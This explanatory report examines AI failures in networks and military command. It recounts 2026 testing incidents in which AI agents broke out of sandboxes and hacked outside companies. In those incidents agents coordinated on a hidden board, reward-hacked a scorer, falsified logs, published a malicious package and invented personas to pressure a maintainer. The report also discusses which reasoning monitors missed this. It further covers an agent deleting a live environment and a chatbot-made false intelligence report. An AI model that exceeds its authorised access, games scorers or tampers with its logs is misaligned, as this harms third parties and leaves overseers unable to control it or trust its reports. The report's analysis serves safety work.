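The slowest errors might be the most expensive. If many lenders use a model that underestimates the risk of a certain type of loan, each loan goes through normally and nothing prompts anyone to halt lending. The Bank compares this with the mispriced debt behind the 2008 financial crisis. By the time the borrowers stop paying, they have spent the money, and lenders can't cancel the loans the way an exchange can cancel mistaken trades.

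## What has happened when AI agents went beyond their limits on computer networks?

The evidence about computer networks is more direct than the evidence about power grids and markets, most of which comes from accidents that involved no AI. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the systems of outside organisations, although nobody at the four companies intended it.

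Nearly all of these break-ins happened during tests. Before releasing a model, developers try to measure how much it could help a criminal hacker. They often use a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an agent must break into a target computer and retrieve hidden text. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop a released model from helping with attacks, because the filters would hide what the model can do. To keep the exercise safe, they rely on a sandbox, a set of computers closed off from the internet and from the developer's other systems. The agents had therefore been told to break into a target, and they went beyond their limits by breaking into other systems.

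### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case grew out of OpenAI's tests of models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. An agent was supposed to solve each task by using one particular flaw in a program. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the trouble back to 12 May, when an agent in an earlier training run could not find a file it needed and left a note asking for it in a shared store of software packages, one of the few services it could reach. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but other agents found notes there and added their own. Within two weeks, some had used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet.

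OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store in the same way. OpenAI admits in its technical report on the incident that on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the store out of service, and investigators found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the managers handling the outage still did not know that the message board existed.

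By the next evening the agents had a new shared channel. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on it by 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They used login keys that Hugging Face's customers had left exposed on the internet, and previously unknown software flaws. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers. Within 13 hours of taking over one server, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They copied four private collections of code and a limited amount of other internal data.

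Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. By then agents were also attacking OpenAI's research machines, which set off an alert on 19 July. OpenAI staff stopped the tests, connected the two events on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden texts without solving the tasks. But they had read a published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's own version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

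OpenAI attributes the incident to misalignment combined with missing safeguards. The agents engaged in reward hacking, which means satisfying a measure of success without doing what it is meant to measure. They also persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI had not applied the protections it uses for the models it sells, or the monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. It estimates that those monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is for the monitors it uses now, after studying the incident, so the earlier version might have done worse.

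The message board also shows an error spreading between agents outside a laboratory experiment. One agent wrote that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if someone with authority had approved. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Some of those who joined in ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

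Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and over a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did. They could not read that much text themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was also one of the two in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the records also contained falsified entries, because the agents had found a way to run one command while the log showed another. The falsifications that the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the scorer, not people. Even so, investigators can rely on an agent's logs only if the agent cannot tamper with them.

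### Connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on 23 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found three incidents by the next day and published them on 30 July. A fourth came to light in August. All four involved exercises built by Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for several developers. The instructions stated that Anthropic's model, Claude, had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

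Each incident involved a different version of Claude, and agents never worked together:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It extracted login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from that system to enter the company's database.
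- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic changed its diagnosis between July and September. At first it thought the cases were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic regrets treating these statements as proof of what the model believed. It had since rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with clearer evidence that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it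 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is the same kind of test as moving the coin in the video game. If a false belief had caused the behaviour, weakening the belief should have changed it.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to the faulty connection and two kinds of misalignment, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic also tested monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated, so OpenAI's confidence in that type of monitor needs some qualification. Monitors that block an agent's actions as it takes them did catch the behaviour.

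Irregular had also left the connection open in tests for other developers. Meta disclosed a case on 5 August and blamed Irregular's misconfiguration, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Unnamed sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the other company's internal environment, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Irregular denied that the model had escaped a sandbox. Meta has not published how many agents were involved or when it first noticed the incident.

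Google's cases date from May but became public only in September, as Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Google had told a Gemini model to steal information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes three runs. In one, the model cracked a password and entered the real company's service, and in the others it used login details it found online to enter two more companies' systems. Google says this was not misalignment, because the model stopped each time once it recognised what it had entered, and that it did not need to disclose the cases publicly because they did no harm. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reports that Irregular says it warned all the developers concerned in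 late July.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own case in the same month. Its testers had deliberately given agents internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

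In the worst incident, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped everything within an hour. They have found no real-world harm, though AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

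All 19 actions came from two models. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) went wrong, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them, so one bad run made others more likely.

AISI attributes the misbehavior to several causes. The agents were persistent, and faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible without going outside it. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The faulty instructions are only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

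### Misconfiguration, misalignment or both?

| Developer or tester | Did someone leave the way out open by mistake? | Did agents carry on despite signs that they should stop? | Time until someone noticed | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, agents broke through the barriers | Yes, many wrote that the attack was out of bounds | Eight days from the first intrusion into Hugging Face | Misalignment, with safeguards missing |
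| Anthropic | Yes | Yes in at least five of seven runs | Up to seven months | Both |
| AISI | No, testers opened it deliberately | Yes, though what the agents took to be real is unclear | Three days | Misalignment, with faulty instructions in some runs |
| Google | Yes | No, by Google's account | Not published | Misconfiguration |
| Meta | Yes | Not published | Not published | Misconfiguration, the rest unresolved |

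Google's explanation is plausible, but it is only about as well supported as Anthropic's was in July. It relies on what the model did at the end of each run, and no outsider has published an analysis of the records. Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself, yet when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack most of the time. Google's model stopped all three times, but it may be less inclined to stop than that record suggests. Google could find out by running the same test.

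Anthropic's cases arguably count as misalignment, although the company found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of its runs and the agents were doing what the exercise demanded, which was to break in and get the flag. The testers wanted the flag only from the fictional target, without harm to anyone else. An agent that tries to get the flag from anywhere has a different goal, much as the coin agent did. The case for misalignment is stronger for OpenAI's agents, some of which stopped working on their own tasks altogether and collected login keys for the group.

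### The judgement of February 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) concluded that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks in the strict sense, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. But they were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously.

By that standard, nobody lost control in July either. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and staff were able to stop them. Anthropic states that no Claude model copied itself out of its test environment, and OpenAI's summary describes no such copying by its agents. Recovery was expensive but far from impossible. OpenAI had to rebuild a group of research machines and shut down a whole family of models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

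Bengio and colleagues based their judgement on capabilities that AI systems lacked, but systems now have several of them. The judgement has held up better than this reasoning. Agents have now worked for days without direction, found unknown flaws in well-defended software, organised themselves in their hundreds and falsified their own records. OpenAI now says that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". When the February report appeared, an early version of Opus 4.6 had also already broken into outside systems, but nobody found out until August.

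The incidents are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. These agents were told to hack, had no filters and in many cases had a task that could not be solved. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of tests and training and found only the same four incidents, but most of those records come from settings where an agent had neither a reason nor a way to attack anyone. Mythos 5 went wrong in about a fifth of its runs at AISI. Neither rate applies to an agent that a utility uses to draft outage reports. OpenAI found that the customer version of the software around its model, with its standard instructions, cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but it measured this on one set of exercises.

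Time to detection is probably the most useful figure for infrastructure operators. The agents took 13 hours to get from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines, and OpenAI took eight days to notice the attack. The company has since told staff to pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Failures in ordinary operation

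Agents with legitimate access can cause trouble without breaking into anything. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, let its AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, causing a 13-hour interruption.

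Amazon confirmed an interruption but disputes the cause. It said the interruption affected only a cost-tracking tool in one region of mainland China. It blamed user error, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Kiro normally asks for approval before it acts.

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible. The permissions allowed the deletion, and Amazon is right that a careless engineer could have misused them just as badly. But the permissions don't explain why the agent chose deletion, which most engineers would consider a drastic way to change a live service. If nobody intended the deletion, it was a malfunction by the definition used here, regardless of who set the permissions. Amazon afterwards required a second person to review changes to live systems,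 which is sensible whether an agent or a person makes the change.

Particle.news' *Meta Confirms Sev 1 Security Incident Tied to Internal AI Agent* describes an agent that posted inaccurate advice on a company forum without anyone's approval. An employee followed the advice and, for about two hours, gave engineers access to company and user data they weren't authorized to see. Meta stressed that a person, not the agent, had made the change and that nobody had mishandled user data. That is true, but a wrong recommendation ordinarily leads to a wrong action because a person follows it.

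Both companies recovered quickly because the damage was confined to one place. The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024, which involved no AI agent, is the clearest example of what happens when damage isn't confined. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system, with the highest privileges a program can have, so that malicious software can't easily switch it off. But a crash in the security software then crashes the whole computer. That morning the company sent its customers a small file that made the program read a 21st item of data where only 20 existed. A fault in a checking program let the mismatch through.

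CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, about 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many could not restart, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment, a common-cause failure across otherwise dissimilar organisations.

An AI agent that manages security or updates across a company's computers would need privileges much like those of CrowdStrike's software. Its failures might vary more from machine to machine than those caused by CrowdStrike's faulty file, because its actions depend on what it finds on each machine. That could limit the number of machines affected, but it would also make the repair harder, because engineers might have to diagnose many different failures, whereas the 8.5 million CrowdStrike crashes all had the same cause.

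### Cyber weapons that act alone

All of these organisations wanted to keep their agents within limits, but armed forces might build agents to break into networks and stay there. Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) that such weapons are technically feasible, and that rivalry between states and the nature of computer networks make them a credible path to catastrophe.

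An agent inside an enemy's network can't count on a link to its commanders, since defenders will look for the link and cut it, so its makers have a reason to let it decide alone. Military and civilian organisations use much of the same software, so an agent that spreads further than planned will soon reach a power company or a hospital. To cause a catastrophe, the agent would have to break into well-protected networks unaided, reach the equipment that controls physical processes, survive the defenders' response and keep running despite its owner's attempts to recall it. AISI's network tests are relevant to each of these abilities, but to different degrees.

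The assumption that AI agents could break into networks looked speculative in 2025 but no longer does. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the designers had planted weaknesses in the network. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, and AISI expected no public model to solve it in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

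On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve this only about one time in 20. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168.

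The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models worked without their usual safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no people or AI responding to alarms. One important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, which Mathur considers an important difference from breaking in from outside (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). But AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*) because the models did original security research that it had not seen before.

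These caveats matter differently to an army than to a criminal. Safeguards on a commercial model hinder a criminal, but an army that trains or obtains its own model can leave them out. An intelligence service can often gain a first foothold in other ways, such as through an informant or a bribed supplier, so the head start also matters less. The lack of defenders matters whoever the attacker is. It's also unclear how far the result extends to the best-protected real systems. In tests on real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but none of the "Elite" ones.

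There is less evidence that agents can reach physical equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's "Cooling Tower" exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes the exercise as an industrial control system. With only ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Zero Energy doesn't show that agents can reach physical equipment, because the goal was an administrator's password data on an office-style network. Blacking out a region would also require knowledge of how its grid behaves.

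Nobody has tested whether such an agent could survive a determined response. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks that the newest models can probably break into some British organisations unaided, but that defenders could detect the attacks and would benefit from reacting in time. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. But the attackers were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from Hugging Face. A military agent would be built to avoid detection, so this case is only limited evidence that defenders would notice one.

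The assumption about recall is the weakest today. The largest models run on specialised computers in data centres, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face sent their commands from OpenAI's machines. An army whose agents work the same way can stop them by switching off its own computers, unless they have already left something behind that works without them. This protection weakens as smaller models improve. No one can centrally switch off open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on hacking tasks. AISI later measured a smaller gap, but doubted whether it predicted how soon they would match the jump that began with Mythos Preview. Haigh expects that in 2027 open-weight models will reach the capability shown in Zero Energy. Even then, to keep running without its owner, an agent would need to find computers powerful enough to run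 it and stay on them without anyone noticing the load.

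## How do AI errors travel through a military chain of command?

Military staff use AI to read, sort and write, and a mistake in that work can lead commanders to deploy ships and aircraft. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes such a case. In the spring, while the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had written the report with a chatbot.

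### The report on the Chinese ship

Special Operations Command Pacific, a US headquarters in Hawaii, had intelligence about a ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and called off the operation.

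That whole account depends on people CNN does not name. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* counts four of them, only two of whom described the preparations to board. The descriptions of the report as "entirely false" and of the episode as one that "almost started a war" come from one or two of these people. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, though a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff", according to the Hindustan Times. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

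It is also unclear how officials caught the error. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts who checked the underlying information, but Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN did not explain how the error was discovered. Nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because in the standard format the chatbot's answer looked like any other intelligence report. Officers who might have doubted a chatbot had no reason to doubt the report. Automation bias can explain why the analyst accepted the answer, but not why the officers who planned the interception did, since they apparently did not know that a machine was involved. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former US Air Force intelligence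 officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on.

Intelligence services made this kind of mistake long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks while the governments argued, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia then found no such chemicals. The affair caused lasting resentment in China but no fighting. Nobody can know whether a boarding in 2026 would have ended as quietly. The risk was presumably higher during a war, and staff who can produce a finished report in minutes leave less time for argument. One of CNN's sources complained that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

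A source, possibly the same one, told CNN that AI had also invented facts elsewhere in the intelligence community. Several sources believed that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough checking. These are impressions and don't establish how often either problem occurs.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American strikes hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The United States at first denied striking the area, and President Trump blamed Iran without evidence. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that a preliminary Pentagon investigation then found the United States responsible.

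The best-documented cause is that an analyst's note never reached the people who needed it. The US military had listed the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, and nobody corrected the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times* and others, adds that the imagery was seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

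People, not AI, made those errors. They put the building on the list and failed to take it off years before anyone connected a language model to American targeting software. A planner working by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building.

Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the school attack, alongside flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited by The Straits Times. The Pentagon had not released the full report by mid-October, and officials planned to withhold it until at least after the November elections, so outsiders do not yet know what the over-reliance consisted of. Central Command, which ran the campaign, used AI heavily on the day of the attack. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that it used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's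 Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. No public evidence shows that the software proposed the school as a target. If it did, it malfunctioned because of faulty data, as the grid assistant with the outdated diagram did.

AI most plausibly contributed by speeding up targeting. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needs half an hour to check the intelligence behind each target, checking them all takes 500 hours of work. US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, that tests the accuracy of the intelligence. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it vetted the school. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

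The shortage of people to do the checking predates the software. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first large AI programme, Project Maven, said the targeting career field had withered over two decades of counterterrorism and that in 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation. This suggests that the earlier version did less rechecking, but the change would not help with a correction stored in a tool that Maven cannot read.

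### What the United States and China are building

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 as a single site where more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors could use commercial AI models. The site started with Google's Gemini and later added Grok and a military version of ChatGPT, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* reports that it had 1.5 million users within six months. Much of what they do there is probably paperwork, but the analyst's question about the manifest would have looked like paperwork too.

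Maven, which is closer to the fighting, brings intelligence together on one screen and proposes and ranks targets for people to approve. The campaign against Iran reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and Project Maven now reports that the system can handle 5,000 targets a day. Maven has used Claude, but the Pentagon has ordered Anthropic's products out of its national security systems in a dispute over contract limits on military use.

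Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 calls for leading American models at all classification levels and an end to what he calls bureaucratic barriers. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common standard for verifying the tools' output. A source familiar with current policy knew of "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops.

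For China, the best public evidence is what its armed forces have tried to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. Some sought software to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media, and others sought help with choosing targets. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. The paper reports that the Chinese military sees decision-support software partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, which is worrying if those officers are also expected to catch the software's errors.

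A request for proposals shows what an army wants, and the requests in this collection were mostly for small contracts lasting three to six months, which suggests experiments. The collection includes no classified documents and covers no major weapons. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the experts it consulted knew of no public information that China had integrated AI into its military at all. This is weak evidence that China has not done so, because it publishes little about its forces.

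Chinese institutes are interested in the kind of tool that failed in the ship case. Recorded Future (2025) found that a state-owned defence institute had applied to patent a military language model trained on five kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and public information. If both countries used such models, an error on one side could lead to an error on the other. For example, an American chatbot might misread a manifest, and US aircraft might take off in response. A Chinese system that monitors public flight data might then report the flights as preparations for a blockade. Each general staff would see real movements by the other that seemed to confirm its own system's false report.

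### The commanders' case

Commanders have good reasons to want these systems. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, but concedes that autonomy helps forces process large amounts of data, decide quickly, and keep working when an enemy jams their communications. Machines also do not tire or panic. An army that declines to use autonomous systems may have to fight one that has these advantages.

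The most humane argument for using software in targeting is that it could catch misidentified targets. People missed several chances over seven years to correct the entry for the Minab school. Some targeting experts hope that software could compare every listed target with public sources such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. Suppose that 20 entries in a list of 1,000 are wrong, and that the software flags 18 of them along with 5% of the correct entries. Analysts would then have 67 targets to review. At half an hour each, that would take about 34 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list, and two wrong entries would remain.

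This seems a stronger case for using AI to check targets than for using it to generate more of them. In the example, the benefit disappears if commanders use the time they save to strike ten times as many places, because ten lists with two errors each contain 20 errors, as many as before. The comparison also helps only if someone with authority has time to act on a flag. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying suspected Hamas members, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

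ARI's main objection is that the advantages and the dangers come from the same conditions. A drone needs autonomy most when jamming cuts it off from its operator, and then nobody can correct it. Jamming also cuts off human pilots and patrols, who have to use their own judgement, but armies have centuries of experience with how lieutenants behave when out of contact and very little with how language models do.

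Writers within the armed forces also disagree about where in the chain of command AI belongs. A War on the Rocks article by an officer who runs dozens of AI agents as a hobby proposes that commanders treat agents as subordinates. Commanders would give the agents a mission, qualify them on real tasks and observe how they behave when out of contact, and would be responsible for every risk. Breaking Defense (2024) reported experts' warning against the temptation to use AI to micromanage a war from headquarters. In Ukraine, large command posts have become targets. If AI went to many small units instead, more people would each have a little power.

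### An army without people who can refuse

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research group Forethought, Stefan Torges (2026) starts from how a military hierarchy works. A general orders a force to take and hold an island, and each level below turns that into narrower orders, until someone is steering a ship to certain coordinates. The system works because people obey, but they also have a little independence. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. A corrupted order from above therefore does not automatically control everyone below.

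Suppose that perfectly obedient machines replace the people in a chain of command one level at a time. The US Air Force has begun the first step by developing drones that fly as wingmen to a crewed aircraft, and a drone can't hesitate as a human wingman could. Next, a lead drone would receive a general task, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and divide the work among the others. In principle, this could continue until one person commands a fully automated force, and whoever controls that position controls the whole force.

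Torges names three ways that concentrated control of a military force could go wrong. An enemy could hack the top of the network, an insider could use it for a coup, or the AI systems themselves could make a catastrophic mistake or pursue goals of their own. The danger grows as fewer people or machines control a decisive share of the force, even before control is fully concentrated.

Replacing people in a chain of command with obedient machines removes a significant safeguard only if those people were reasonably likely to stop a corrupted order. If an order has to pass through five people, and each independently has a 20% chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Replacing three of them with obedient machines lowers that chance to 36%, and replacing all five lowers it to zero. But if each person has only a 1% chance of stopping the order, all five together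 stop it about 5% of the time, so replacing them makes little difference.

How far an AI error travels depends a great deal on how often people refuse orders, and the historical record suggests that they seldom do. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, some American soldiers would not shoot civilians, and a helicopter crew landed to protect a group of villagers, but the company killed hundreds. Routine makes refusal rarer still. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that someone who has to approve a thousand targets in a day is rubber-stamping them. *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026), a commentary, cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. It stopped so often with meaningless error messages that its operators learned to press a key and carry on, and in one case an operator unknowingly gave a patient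 repeated overdoses.

Rare refusals can still matter, because leaders try to avoid giving orders they expect subordinates to refuse. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards. Other plotters may never have attempted a coup because they expected their own forces to refuse. A count of refusals would leave out those cases and so understate what human soldiers prevent.

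Officials stopped the interception of the ship because someone rechecked a report that had already set aircraft moving. Torges wants to preserve this kind of independence. It did not help at Minab, where the crew who launched the missiles had a set of coordinates and no way of knowing that a school stood there. People can refuse an order they recognise as wrong, but they usually cannot tell when an order is based on false information.

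### Integrity, containment and soundness

Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard from nuclear forces, which also put overwhelming force under the control of a handful of people:

- **Integrity of command** ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders. Units check a cryptographic signature on each order, and engineers harden the systems that carry it.
- **Containment** limits the damage from one compromised position. No single commander or machine can reach too much of the force, and the units don't all share one vulnerability.
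- **Soundness of command** puts a check on the orders themselves. More than one party has to agree before the force acts, or the units below refuse orders that fail a narrow test such as legality.

Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, because both protect their own control against hackers and misaligned systems. Soundness limits what commanders can do, and it usually takes effect only if they agree to it. Torges therefore reasonably expects them to resist it. The vetting step in American targeting partly fits this pattern, since a commander can decide whether to use it.

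Commanders may accept checks on their information much more readily than checks on their intentions. A second opinion on whether a ship is carrying nuclear parts helps the admiral who will take the blame for boarding it, while someone planning a coup does not want a second opinion on whether it is legal. Commanders' main objection to checks on their information may be the delay.

Neither integrity checks nor containment would have stopped the false report. Integrity checks would have correctly confirmed that it came from a real analyst at a real command. Containment might have limited its spread, but the report would still have reached the officers planning the interception, because they needed to receive intelligence reports. American decentralisation already provides some containment, since a defect in one command's tool need not affect another's, but it also means that nobody checks all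 the tools to the same standard. Using several suppliers would add only a little more containment, since their models tend to share errors.

### Could machines refuse unlawful orders?

An obvious reply to Torges is to build automated units that can refuse orders. Torges allows for this, since soundness includes refusal by the units below, and one case makes the idea more plausible. In December 2025, soon after GenAI.mil opened, a user described an order to kill two survivors of a strike on a boat. According to Futurism's *Strike One*, the chatbot called it "an unambiguously illegal order" that a service member would have to disobey. The description resembled a real American strike in the Caribbean that September, which the Trump administration has defended as lawful.

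Machines could be better than people at refusing unlawful orders, because they do not fear a court martial or the contempt of their unit. Testers could also give them thousands of unlawful orders before deployment and count how many they carry out, which no army can do with its recruits.

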